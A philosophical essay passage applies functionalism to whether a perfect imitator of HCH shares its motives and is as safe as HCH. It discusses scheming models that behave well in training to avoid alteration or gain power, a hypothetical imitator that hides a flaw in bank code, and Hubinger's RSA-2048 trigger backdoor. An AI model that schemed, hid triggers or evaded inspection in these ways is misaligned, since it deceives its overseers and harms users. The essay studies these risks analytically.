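Whether the counting machine and the plain machine share any inner states depends on how we count states. If we ignore the words "even" and "odd", the counting machine's states obey the plain machine's table exactly. For any machine whose outputs depend only on its state and input, we can group the states it can reach by what it would go on to do from each, and the groups will obey the table of the simplest machine with the same behaviour. This works even for Block's lookup-table machine, because we can group the points in its tree from which the rest of the conversation would go the same way. So if functionalists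 allowed any grouping to count as a state, every perfect match would share its target's simplest machine table, and causal-role functionalism would collapse into behaviourism as well.

Functionalists have long known of a related problem. Suppose you shout "one" at a bucket of water twice. You could label the bucket's condition at each moment with a state from a machine table, and call the heat it gives off its output. Block replies that the bucket doesn't really have those states, because a system that had them would also have to produce the right results for inputs that nobody gave. This requirement excludes the bucket but not the grouped tree, which stores the right reply to every input.

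A better defence is to require that each state has its effects as a unit, which rules out a list of cases that an observer has put together. It also helps to describe several states at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that a state in a machine table is the total state of the system, whereas most functionalists now want to describe beliefs and desires that exist side by side. For example, a person can keep wanting to stay dry while her belief about the weather changes.

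### Wanting to win as a place in a theory

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defined a mental state as whatever occupies a certain causal role, meaning whatever has the specified connections to stimuli, responses and other mental states. He showed how to define many mental states together, using the example of a detective who describes conspirators X, Y and Z by what each did to the victim and to the others. The names then refer to whoever did those things. Lewis wasn't sure that the label "functionalist" fitted him, because people used it in so many ways. In *Reduction of Mind* he described himself as an ex-Rylean who kept part of Ryle's legacy.

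The method starts from a theory that uses mental words. A small theory of wanting to win at tic-tac-toe might run:

- Being shown a position causes a player to believe, of each legal move, that it leads to a win, a draw or a loss against the best replies.
- Wanting to win, together with those beliefs, causes the player to make a move with the best result.
- If the beliefs changed and the want stayed the same, the player would make a move that the new beliefs favoured.

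The next step is to replace the mental words with variables. Let W stand for the want, and let B(m, r) stand for the belief that move m leads to result r. With nine squares and three possible results, there are 27 such beliefs. The definition is then:

x wants to win = there are states W and B(1, win), …, B(9, loss) such that

1. being shown a position causes x to be in B(m, r) for each legal move m, where r is the result that m leads to;
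2. W and these B states together cause x to make a move with the best r;
3. if x were in W but in different B states, x would make a move with the best r according to those states;
4. x is in W.

Putting the words "there are states" in front of the first three clauses forms a *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose technique Lewis adapted. The definition avoids circularity, as Schlosser's did, because it describes inner states only by their relations to one another, to positions and to moves.

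The search player satisfies the definition. In the position described earlier, where squares 3, 6 and 9 are empty, it works out scores of +1, 0 and −1 for them. These stored scores play the role of the B states. The part of the program that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and then takes the highest score, plays the role of W. If somebody stops the program just before it chooses and changes the score for square 3 to −1, the player will move to 6, as clause 3 requires.

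The table player has only the entry "3" beside the string for that position. Nothing inside it corresponds to a belief about square 6 or square 9. Changing the entry to 6 would make the table play 6, but it wouldn't change any belief about where moves lead. So the table doesn't satisfy the definition, even though it matches the search player on all 4,520 positions.

The definition also helps with the version of the search program that reverses every score and picks the lowest, and so supposedly wants to lose. The state that scores square 3 as −1 arises because a move there completes a row, and it causes the program to make that move, so it plays the role of the belief that square 3 wins. The plus and minus signs are only labels, which the definition replaces with variables, so the reversed program wants to win. A causal-role functionalist can say this without appealing to simplicity.

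However, the definition so far also fits the woman whom a sponsor pays to play like the search player. Her desire for money and her belief that the sponsor will pay combine with her beliefs about moves to cause the same choices. Perhaps she does want to win, but only as a means to being paid. To define wanting to win for its own sake, we have to add that W would remain if the player stopped believing that winning brought anything else. Her W would disappear if she stopped believing that the sponsor would pay. The added clause distinguishes her from a keen player even if no message could shake that belief, because it concerns what would happen if she lost the belief for any reason.

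Functionalists also disagree about what a want is. Lewis thought that "pain" refers to whatever state plays the role of pain in a given creature, which could be a neural state in a person and an electronic one in a robot. Block compares this to "the winning number", which refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Others identify pain with the higher-level property of having some state in that role, so the person and the robot share the same property. Both sides accept that a person and a robot could share a motive despite being made of different materials, but they disagree about how to describe what is shared.

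### What Blockhead lacks

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson accept Block's verdict on the lookup-table machine and try to explain what is wrong with the machine. In their version, the tree covers the whole life of a man called Jones. It starts with every combination of light, pressure and other stimuli that could reach his body at the first moment of his life, lists his response to each, and continues for 150 years. A chip inside Jones's twin contains the tree and controls all the twin's movements.

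They argue that the twin is unintelligent because thinking requires later thoughts to depend on earlier ones in the right way. Suppose a brain scientist inserts a probe into your brain, and this causes the thought that enables you to announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Your announcement isn't a sign of your intelligence, because the thought didn't develop from your other thoughts. They reject the explanation that the twin is unintelligent because its responses are fixed in advance. If determinism is true, our responses are fixed too, and adding some randomness wouldn't make anyone more rational.

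The twin's inputs affect which part of the tree it uses next, but the contents of that part were already there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending you to another recipe for the sauce. Following the duck recipe leads you to the sauce recipe but doesn't affect its contents.

Every program is arguably static in this sense. The drinks machine's table is also complete before anyone inserts a coin, and the coins only determine which state the machine is in. But a state can have parts, and one part can affect several replies. When an ordinary program stores the judge's name, as in McDermott's example, that one item affects its replies to a question about the name and to a question about how many letters the name has. In the tree, the two replies are separate entries, and neither depends on a stored name. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's condition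 seems to need this distinction between a shared stored item and separate entries, since it would otherwise exclude too much.

Like Block's psychologism, their condition allows for Martians who think differently from people, as long as the Martians' conclusions depend on their earlier steps. They also think the condition is part of common sense, since everybody knows that our beliefs depend on what we believed before and what has happened to us since. They therefore see Blockhead as a counterexample to input-output functionalism but not to a functionalism that takes its causal roles from common sense. Pautz and Stoljar explain that Block leans towards a computational account of intelligence. Blockhead isn't intelligent on that account either, because it doesn't perform the right computations.

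### Three imitators of HCH

The definition of a perfect match puts the whole conversation into each query, so an imitator of HCH needs no memory between queries. The states that matter are the ones it goes through between receiving a query and answering it. Consider three imitators that match HCH perfectly:

- The *simulator* models each person in the tree, including what Hugh thinks as he considers the question, and works out what he would write.
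- The *shortcut network* uses methods that the people don't. Asked to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the people might split the list among themselves, while the network multiplies 1,000 by 1,001 and halves the result. To match perfectly, it must also reproduce any slips the people would make.
- The *table* stores HCH's answer to every query.

Causal-role functionalists divide over where the roles come from. Common-sense functionalists take them from what everybody knows about beliefs and desires, whereas *psychofunctionalists* take them from the best scientific psychology. This affects the verdicts:

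| | Simulator | Shortcut network | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's interpretivism | Shares HCH's motives, as far as answers can show them | The same | The same |
| Input-output functionalism | Shares them | Shares them | Shares them |
| Block's psychologism | Depends on the processing; Block doubts that such simulators think | Depends on the processing | Has none |
| Common-sense functionalism | The simulated people have them, if their links to the world are adequate | Shares them if it has states with the right roles | Has none |
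| Psychofunctionalism | The same, if the simulation is detailed enough | Probably doesn't share them | Has none |

The simulator seems the easiest case for a causal-role functionalist, but it raises the question of who has the motives. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a version of John Searle's Chinese room, in which an English speaker called Tex follows a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters that he doesn't understand. In their version, the book is a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman, and Tex's work controls a robot. They say that this creates a person, Lin, who is made up of the book, the robot, the radio link and parts of Tex's brain. Lin might believe that she is entering Kowloon, while Tex, in a laboratory in Dallas, might never have heard of the place. In the same way, a Macintosh can run Windows even though its own operating system has no information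 about the Windows menus.

The simulated Hughs might want to answer well while the system that runs them wants something else or nothing at all. If that system always passes on their answers, no query will reveal the difference. Whether the imitator shares HCH's motives then depends on whether we mean the simulated people or the system running them.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also think that the room without the robot understands no Chinese, however good its answers are, because it responds only to sentences and not to the things they describe. It can't respond appropriately to a book, so it doesn't know what "book" means. If they are right, the same objection applies to all three imitators, since they only exchange text. Functionalists who describe inputs as signals in the nerves don't face this objection in the same form, because a simulation can supply the signals.

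The shortcut network is the hardest to classify without looking inside it. Its use of a formula doesn't count against it, because a person who wanted the right answer might use the same formula. We would need to know whether it has one state that represents an answer as correct, and a second that combines with the first to cause it to give that answer. If it reaches its replies by thousands of separate tricks that never involve anything like correctness, it doesn't share Hugh's desire to get the question right, even though it always answers as he does.

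### How closely the roles must correspond

The small theory of wanting to win is too strict in one respect. A search player might stop as soon as it finds a winning move. In the example position, it examines square 3, sees that playing there wins, and does so without forming a belief about squares 6 or 9. If it always examines the squares in order, it makes the same moves as the original player, but it violates clause 1, which requires a belief about every legal move. Skipping unnecessary checks is no reason to conclude that it doesn't want to win.

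We can fix this by requiring beliefs only about the moves that the player considers. But if we relax the theory further, a lookup table can satisfy it. Suppose the theory said only that being shown a position causes some state associated with a move, and that W and this state cause the player to make that move. The table's entry and the mechanism that reads it would meet these conditions. Block makes a similar point with a theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A simple machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "Ouch" could satisfy this theory without feeling anything.

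Making the roles very detailed causes the opposite problem. Block and Fodor noticed that some people say "damn" when they stub a toe and others say "darn". The difference can matter psychologically, so a complete theory has to include it. If you say one and I say the other, your pain has different effects from mine, and every state connected to our pains differs too, including the desire to avoid them. If we follow these connections far enough, you and I share almost no mental states.

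A perfect match removes differences in what the systems say, since both would write "damn" or both would write "darn", but inner differences remain and can spread in the same way. If one unusual step in the shortcut network's reasoning made all its motives different from Hugh's, then Hugh might not share his own motives from the day before if he had learned a new method of addition overnight, and a standard that strict is useless for comparing motives.

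Block argued in 1978 that no version of functionalism could avoid both liberalism and chauvinism. His main examples there concerned pain and conscious experience, for which it is easier to doubt that any causal role is enough. He has been more willing to accept functional accounts of belief and desire. Pautz and Stoljar describe his example of Commander Data, who has a counterpart for every state and causal relation in common-sense psychology, but whose brain works on entirely different principles from ours. They say Block holds that Data has beliefs and desires, but leaves open whether he has experiences.

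Common-sense roles are a reasonable standard for a desire such as Hugh's wish to answer correctly. By that standard, having the desire would involve at least changing his answer if he came to think it was wrong, using a different method if he thought it more reliable, and still caring about getting it right if he stopped expecting a reward. It wouldn't involve carrying digits in a particular way when he adds. There will still be borderline cases, and we may have to say that some imitators partly share Hugh's motives.

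### Goals in the mechanism

Alignment researchers have drawn a similar distinction for goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system *behaviourally* goal-directed if treating it as pursuing a goal helps us predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if doing so helps us predict its inner structure. Roughly, we should be able to separate a mechanistically goal-directed system into a goal and a process that pursues it.

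The post illustrates this with two kinds of simple machine that read strings of symbols. A deterministic machine is in one state at a time, while a non-deterministic one may follow several paths at once. Any non-deterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, though it may need far more states. For example, to recognise strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, a non-deterministic machine needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. The deterministic machine for this task has a deterministic mechanism, but its behaviour is non-deterministic in the sense that the non-deterministic description is much shorter. Similarly, the tic-tac-toe table wants to win only in the behavioural sense.

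The post conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness tend to go together when goals are complicated enough and surroundings varied enough. If so, a system that reliably pursued its apparent goal would contain an explicit representation of that goal and an explicit process of optimisation. The post doesn't prove this, and it leaves open how much "cached optimization" rules of thumb could hold. The tic-tac-toe table is an example of such cached optimization.

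One commenter objected to the post's example of two maze-solving programs, one that uses good rules of thumb and one that searches systematically. The commenter wrote that the two would behave differently in some maze, and that if two mechanisms really did behave alike in all situations, their inner differences would be irrelevant. The first point is fair for real systems, because researchers can test them on only some mazes and could miss the difference. The second restates input-output functionalism, and a causal-role functionalist has no reason to accept it unless "all situations" includes changes inside the system.

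### Clean and messy goals

So far W has been a single state that we could point to. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, calls goal-directedness *clean* when a system's thinking divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine consists of knowledge, planning and other abilities, and training could point it at a different goal by changing only the slot's contents. In *messy* goal-directedness, behaviour that looks like pursuing a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and local rules of thumb, and it is hard to say where the goals end and the abilities begin. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

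He suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but someone may also take a cookie from a jar without having wanted one until she walked past. If having a motive required a separate internal part that represented the goal, Hugh might not have any motives. A causal-role functionalist should therefore allow many parts of a system to play the role of W together. Hugh's desire to be right might consist of a habit of checking, unease about unresolved questions and a dislike of being corrected, provided that together they respond to his beliefs as the role requires.

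Messiness also makes perfect actors less likely, because a person's values can affect their abilities and so show in their work. Carlsmith imagines two men of equal ability who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal-welfare causes, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys doing the tasks efficiently. Bob would probably do the job less well, because pity would make him gentler with the animals and distress would distract him.

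An imitator of HCH whose other motives leaked into its answers, as Bob's do, wouldn't match HCH perfectly. To match while wanting something else, it would have to keep its own aim separate enough from the abilities it uses to copy HCH. Carlsmith finds it plausible, though he doesn't press the point, that a scheming model needs cleaner goals than one that simply performs well. A perfect actor may still be possible, since spies and bored employees manage impressive performances. But a researcher who knew that an imitator's thinking was thoroughly messy would have some reason to doubt that it was such an actor.

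### Testing a goal by changing the inside

Causal-role functionalism holds that a claim about a system's goal is a claim about what would happen if its inner states changed. An engineer with access to those states could test the claim by changing one of them while keeping the query the same.

In the search player, she could leave the scores alone and make the program pick the lowest-scoring move instead of the highest-scoring one when it chooses its own move. In the example position it would play 9, which lets O win. It would also make the worst available move in every other position, because the same part of the program chooses the move in all of them. To get the same result from the table, she would have to rewrite its entries one at a time, because each entry affects only one position.

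An imitator of HCH would need changes to its beliefs as well. Suppose the engineer has found the states that represent what HCH would say, what the correct answer is and whether the query might be a test. She could then compare three suspected motives:

| Suspected motive | Change to the model, with the query unchanged | What the motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| To answer correctly | It comes to represent HCH's answer as mistaken | It gives the answer it now represents as correct |
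| To give HCH's answer | The same change | It still gives HCH's answer |
| To avoid being altered, by copying HCH | It stops representing the query as a possible test | It stops copying HCH whenever another answer serves its aim better |

No query could produce the change in the last row, because no message would convince the suspicious model that training had ended. The engineer can remove the suspicion without persuading the model. The same change would not affect a model that only wanted to answer correctly.

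Such a test can mislead. Changing a network at random also alters its answers, so the engineer needs to compare her change with random ones of the same size. She also needs separate evidence of what the states are. If she calls a state a belief about tests only because changing it produced the result she expected, she repeats the mistake of labelling the bucket after the event. The change should also have the predicted effects on many unrelated queries, since a desire to be correct would affect answers about history as well as arithmetic.

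A messy system may have no single state to change. The engineer might find that one alteration makes the model less careful about arithmetic and another makes it less willing to admit mistakes, but none removes its concern for correctness as a whole. The model could then have the motive in the way Hugh does, or it could have only a collection of habits that happen to agree with his. To decide, she would have to check whether the parts respond together when the model's beliefs change. For instance, she could check whether learning that a source is unreliable changes the model's answers on every subject for which it had relied on that source.

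## The view that a perfect match is safe whatever is inside

If the engineer's test showed that the imitator copies HCH only to avoid being altered, she would probably refuse to use it. On a more practical view, she would have no reason to refuse if she also knew that it gave HCH's answers on every query. A system that only answers queries can do harm only through its answers, so the imitator would be as safe as HCH whatever its motives, even if it were a lookup table with none.

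People who disagree about the imitator's motives can all accept this, because the practical view concerns only what happens when people use the system.

### Why matching answers lead to matching events

A system's answers influence what people ask it next, so a proof that the same answers have the same effects has to cover whole histories of interaction. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) provide a suitable setting in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They model both the system and the world with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far, so they don't need to assume that the world ever returns to an earlier state.

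Let qₜ be the query in round t and aₜ the answer. The transcript hₜ lists every query and answer up to and including round t. Let μ(qₜ | hₜ₋₁) be the probability that the world sends query qₜ after the transcript hₜ₋₁. The world here includes the users, the people they talk to and anything else that the answers might affect. A system S gives answer aₜ with probability S(aₜ | qₜ). The probability of a whole transcript is then the product

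P_S(hₙ) = μ(q₁) · S(a₁ | q₁) · μ(q₂ | h₁) · S(a₂ | q₂) · … · μ(qₙ | hₙ₋₁) · S(aₙ | qₙ)

Now let M be a perfect match for the target T. We can show by induction that both give every transcript the same probability. Before the first round there is only the empty transcript, which has probability 1 for both. Suppose that M and T agree on every transcript of t − 1 rounds, and take any transcript hₜ that continues one of these by a further query and answer. Then

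P_M(hₜ) = P_M(hₜ₋₁) · μ(qₜ | hₜ₋₁) · M(aₜ | qₜ)
= P_T(hₜ₋₁) · μ(qₜ | hₜ₋₁) · T(aₜ | qₜ)
= P_T(hₜ)

If each transcript so far has the same probability with M as with T, the same is true after the next round, because the world is the same in both cases and M matches T on every query. The probabilities therefore stay equal for any number of rounds.

For any harm, let H(h) be the probability that it happens if the transcript is h. The total probability of the harm is

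P_S(harm) = Σ P_S(h) · H(h)

with the sum running over all transcripts. Since P_M(h) = P_T(h) for each of them, the harm is equally likely with either system. This also holds for harms that depend on an endless future, because two probability distributions over infinite histories that agree on every finite beginning agree on everything.

For example, a man asks how to mend a faulty socket. HCH tells him to call an electrician with probability 0.7 and explains the repair with probability 0.3. If it explains the repair, he has a 1 per cent chance of getting a shock. If it tells him to call an electrician, there is a 20 per cent chance that he will reply that he can't afford one, and HCH then explains the repair half the time. By then he is impatient and has a 2 per cent chance of a shock. The probability that he gets a shock is

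0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0044

The figures 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 describe HCH's answers, so they are the same for a perfect imitator. The other figures describe the man. The calculation doesn't depend on how either system arrives at its answers.

### The conditions of the proof

The argument that a perfect match is safe relies on four conditions:

- The match covers every query, including those that could arise only after strange or hostile conversations. A query must also contain everything in the past that can influence the answer, so if the system remembers other conversations, those memories count as part of the query.
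- The system affects the world only through its answers, and the world responds only to them. Separate answers must also be independent draws. If HCH would tell an investor to sell half the time, a million copies of the imitator that shared a single coin toss would each match HCH, but they might tell a million investors to sell on the same day.
- Nobody alters the imitator. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that two networks can give the same output for every input and still behave differently after one further step of training.
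- HCH is itself safe.

The proof that the transcripts are equally likely doesn't use the last condition, that HCH is safe. It shows only that the imitator is as safe as HCH, so we need that condition to conclude that the imitator is safe.

### "Safe" and "as safe as HCH"

If HCH would explain to a plausible stranger how to make a poison, a perfect imitator would explain it just as often. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* shared another reader's concern that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would therefore not be safe either.

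The comparison also puts HCH in the imitator's position. An imitator might answer a hundred million people a day, each within seconds, so we have to ask what would happen if HCH did the same, and nobody has any experience of that. Advice that is sensible for one person can be harmful if everyone receives it at once. The good advice Hugh gives in his office is therefore only weak evidence that HCH would be safe in the imitator's position.

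The proof works for any target, so the choice of target matters. Hubinger contrasts copying HCH with another scheme, in which developers train the model to win the approval of a human who consults an earlier version of it. If training succeeds completely, the result is generally a tree in which humans alternate with models that each seek the approval of a human further down, rather than HCH. A perfect copy of this tree would be exactly as safe as the tree, but Hubinger thinks the tree's safety would be hard to guarantee, because the models might learn to manipulate the people who judge them.

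He is more hopeful about HCH because it consists entirely of people, and developers can control what those people do. He also says the case for training a model to imitate HCH depends on whether HCH is aligned, which is a separate question from whether the imitation is good.

Cohen and Hutter argue that some targets are safe in themselves, at least with respect to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. The argument is good for a single person but weaker for HCH. A tree of a billion copies of Hugh could do things that no human has ever done, so we can't use history to rule out what it might do.

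### Why a betrayal would break the match

A perfect imitator of HCH could not wait for an opportunity and then do something HCH would not do, because its behaviour would no longer match. Suppose an imitator plans to behave well until a bank uses it to write software, and then to hide a flaw in the code that lets it move money. To carry out the plan, it must put the flaw in its answer to a request for code. Unless HCH would write the same flawed code with the same probability, the two systems differ on that request, so the imitator was never a perfect match.

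This follows from the proof in reverse. If any event is more likely with M than with T, some transcript must be too. The transcript's two probabilities must first differ at some round, and since the world behaves the same way in both cases, the difference must come from the answer to that round's query.

The actor can still intend to betray its users and never do so, because no possible query gives it the opportunity. It might be waiting for a sign that no message could convey. This intention affects nobody unless someone later changes the system, which the third condition excludes.

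The argument also covers an imitator that plans to betray people only when they can't find out. A perfect match requires the same answer to every query, whether or not anyone checks it, so the imitator has to behave just as well in secret.

### Exact copies and trained ones

Alignment researchers rarely dispute any of this. They disagree mostly about what training will produce, and a claim about a perfect match is easily confused with a claim about a model that scored well in training. Hubinger separates *outer alignment*, the question of whether we would like a model that really tried to achieve the goal we trained it on, from *inner alignment*, the question of how to ensure that training produces such a model. His claim about HCH answers the outer question. He adds that training methods that would all reach HCH with infinite data may produce quite different models with finite data.

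In *Against mimicry*, a post from his AI control blog that appears on Arbital, Christiano makes a similar distinction about a simpler system, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its great advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless you would in its place. Christiano thinks this rules out most catastrophes in an exceptionally simple and robust way. But he considers the approach seriously flawed because most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly.

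In Christiano's example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds on 95 per cent of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5 per cent. A robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in almost exactly the way the person does. If the robot knocks them over with probability r, the chance that it does the same thing as the person on a given attempt is 0.05 × r, which is highest when r = 1. By this measure, the robot therefore imitates the person best if it fails every time. People want it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate us doesn't guarantee that it won't do things we wouldn't do.

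The same thing could happen when developers distil HCH into a smaller model. Suppose HCH proves a difficult theorem 95 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a confused argument. A model that can't find the proof may be able to reproduce the confused argument perfectly, and training would then push it towards confused arguments. Such a model wouldn't match HCH, so this is no objection to the proof about perfect matches, but it does show that the closest imitation a model can manage may be much worse than HCH.

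The proof also has an approximate version for nearly perfect models. Suppose that, on every query, the imitator and HCH can be run side by side in such a way that they choose the same answer with probability at least 1 − δ. They would then agree on all of n rounds with probability at least 1 − nδ, so the probability of any given harm would be at most nδ higher with the imitator than with HCH. If δ is one in a billion, a million rounds would raise that probability by at most one in a thousand.

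However, this requires a small error on every query. Training gives at best a small average error on the queries that the trainer draws. Cohen and colleagues report an earlier result for a learner with an average error of ε in the situations that the person it copies would encounter. Its errors over n rounds can grow as fast as n²ε, because a single mistake can put it in a situation that the person never got into, where it may be wrong every time afterwards. The chance of a first mistake in any round is at most ε, and a mistake in the first round can spoil all n rounds, one in the second n − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

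ε · (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = ε · n(n + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to others.

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner to avoid this. It considers several models of the person it is copying and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, it uses 0.4. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to choose. They prove that if an event would be unlikely if the person acted throughout, there is also a limit on how likely it is with the learner. They call such a learner "relatively" safe, the same qualification as in "as safe as HCH".

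In one illustration of the method, a learner imitates a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner started with 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients asked for a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so she handled roughly 4 per cent of the requests. The guarantee assumes that one of the learner's models describes the person correctly and that she is available to answer. For HCH the second assumption fails, because nobody can run the ideal tree.

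Replacing a trusted system with a learned prediction of it can also undermine other safeguards. One common safeguard penalises an agent for moving too far from a policy its developers trust. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find this method unreliable when developers measure the distance from a learned model of that policy rather than the policy itself.

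### Rare inputs that testing cannot produce

The most troubling difference between a perfect match and a good score in training involves queries that a trainer could never produce. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored when he wrote. A trainer can't write such an input, so the model will behave well throughout training. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model can recognise them by multiplying them together, which is much easier than finding them.

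This model is not a perfect match for HCH. The possible queries include strings that contain the factors, whether or not anyone can find them, and the model would answer some of those differently from HCH. So the example doesn't affect the proof, but it shows that no amount of good behaviour in training establishes the proof's first condition.

Even a model that goes wrong at random is hard to rule out by testing. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably with some fixed probability p on each step, independently of the others. Suppose we start by regarding every value of p as equally likely and then see n acceptable steps. The chance that the next m steps are also all acceptable is

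∫ pᵐ · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

with p running from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one failure is then m/(n + m + 1), so a million faultless steps in training would leave about an even chance of a failure in the next million. Hubinger notes that starting with all values of p equally likely is conservative, because we might have reasons to think that random failures are rare. But the calculation also assumes that the queries in use resemble those in training, and a model that is looking for an opportunity will look for differences between them, such as the date.

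Cohen and Hutter doubt that training a model to imitate people would produce one with a hidden plan. The plan requires some part of the network to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its present outputs determine how training will change it, and that its later outputs will affect the outside world. That part needs none of these beliefs to help predict what a person would say, and it can treat the world as ending when the calculation does. The network must also contain another part that makes the prediction. During training, the scheming part would only ever approve that prediction, and as they put it, "a rock could do that". They expect training to replace the scheming part with something simpler.

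Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this second argument is not decisive and depends on how the network is built, especially on whether the two parts share some of their weights. The first argument seems less secure for an imitator of HCH than for a simple predictor, because predicting what Hugh would say about machine learning requires knowing a good deal about how people train networks. Cohen and Hutter distinguish between understanding the outside world and believing that one's own actions affect it, and they think the extra belief makes a model more complicated. That may be so, but one such belief would be enough to make the rest of the plan available. Their opponents can accept that an exact copy would be safe, because the scheming model they describe stops imitating people once training is over.

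### What makes a system safe and what counts as evidence

Nobody can compare an imitator with HCH on every query, so one might object that the practical view is useless. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to *black-box testing*, in which engineers check a program only by its inputs and outputs. Such tests establish that the program is correct only on the paths through it that they used. In practice, our confidence would have to rest on what we know about the imitator's insides. Hubinger draws this conclusion about rare inputs, for which he thinks it will be very hard to get any meaningful guarantee without looking inside a model to a significant degree.

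To deal with such inputs, Christiano proposed that an adversary should search for situations in which a model behaves badly, and that it could describe a situation without producing the actual input. For Hubinger's example, the description would be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Somebody then has to judge what the model would do without being able to try it, which again requires understanding how the model works.

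The objection is right about evidence, but it doesn't show that the practical view is wrong about what safety is. A bridge is safe if it will carry the loads that cross it. Engineers can't test it with every load it will carry, so they examine the steel for cracks, which matter because they can lead to a collapse. In the same way, a hidden aim matters to an imitator's users because it could lead to a harmful answer. If it never would, on any query, it does them no harm.

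*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* argues that alignment differs from ordinary conformity to a specification because the tester wants to discover values hidden inside the model. On the practical view, a developer who wants to copy HCH needn't accept this. HCH's answers are a specification, though nobody can write it out, and the developer only needs to know whether the model conforms to it on every query.

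An inspector who wants to establish that an imitator of HCH is safe should look for anything that could make its answers differ from HCH's, and a hidden aim is only one possible cause. Suppose a lookup table is meant to hold HCH's answers to medical questions, but one entry recommends 50 milligrams of a drug where HCH would recommend 5. A search for bad motives would miss this error because the table has no motives. A sincere imitator could make the same mistake.

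But a hidden aim is a particularly worrying example, so the engineer was right to be alarmed when she found one. She knows only that her imitator matches HCH on the queries she has tried, and she has now learned that it has a reason to answer differently whenever it thinks it can do so safely. That makes the match much less likely to hold on other queries. If she had already been certain that it matched on every query, she would have learned nothing from the discovery about what the imitator would do.

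Inspecting the inside can also give the wrong verdict. Hubinger points out that training a model to pass an inspection could make its workings so obscure that it passes without meeting the standard. A perfect imitator could also fail if its workings were too complicated for the inspector to follow. Hubinger says in a footnote that the scheme works only if at least one perfect imitator of HCH can convince the overseer that it won't cause a catastrophe.

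Understanding how a system works isn't always enough, either. Anyone could learn in a minute how a lookup table finds its replies, but they would still have to read every entry to be sure the table was safe.

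## Whether HCH has motives that an imitator could share

Someone who had read every entry in a table of HCH's answers would know what HCH says, but might still not know what its motives are, or whether it has any. Because HCH is made up of many people, "HCH's motives" could mean the motives of each person in it, a motive that belongs to the tree as a whole, or the purpose of whoever asked the question.

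The asker's purpose is the easiest to rule out. Suppose two people send HCH the same message, asking how to keep a neighbour's dog quiet at night. One wants to sleep and the other plans to burgle the house. Because the messages are identical, HCH answers both in the same way, and so does a perfect imitator. The answers don't depend on the asker's purpose, so neither system can have adopted it. The people in the tree may well want to help whoever is asking, but that is their own motive, and they can have it without sharing the asker's.

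Each person in the tree has motives, but he sees only the question that reached him and the answers to the questions he asks in turn. If Hugh, at the top, is working out how to get a rope across a river, a copy of him may receive only the question "How wide is the river at the old mill?" The copy wants to get the width right but doesn't know why it matters. All the copies share Hugh's general wish to answer well, but each is trying to answer a different question.

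### A billion people in place of a brain

The remaining possibility is that the tree as a whole wants something. *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a system made of people that may or may not have a mind. Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, a set of buttons controls the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. Each man has one simple task. For instance, when the card says G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out a machine table that describes you, so the body does what you would do.

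Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion of them, each with a two-way radio. Satellites display the letter where everyone can see it. For an hour, they do the work of your brain and control the body by radio.

Functionalists who think that carrying out the right table is enough to have a mind must say that this system has your mental states. Block doubts that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

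HCH resembles the Chinese system because a great many people, each with a small job, together produce one system's answers, and none of them needs to know what the whole is doing. The ten-level tree that Christiano discussed would need about as many people as that system. HCH would be far slower than a brain, but Block doesn't think speed matters, since we might meet intelligent creatures whom we could understand only by watching time-lapse films.

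However, the little men need hardly any intelligence, whereas each Hugh understands his question and uses his judgement. The little men also copy the organisation of one particular mind, and nobody designed HCH to do that. A functionalist can credit the hollow-headed body with your wish for a cup of tea because one of its states has the same causes and effects as your wish. She could credit HCH with a wish only if she found a state of the tree that plays such a role, and there may not be one.

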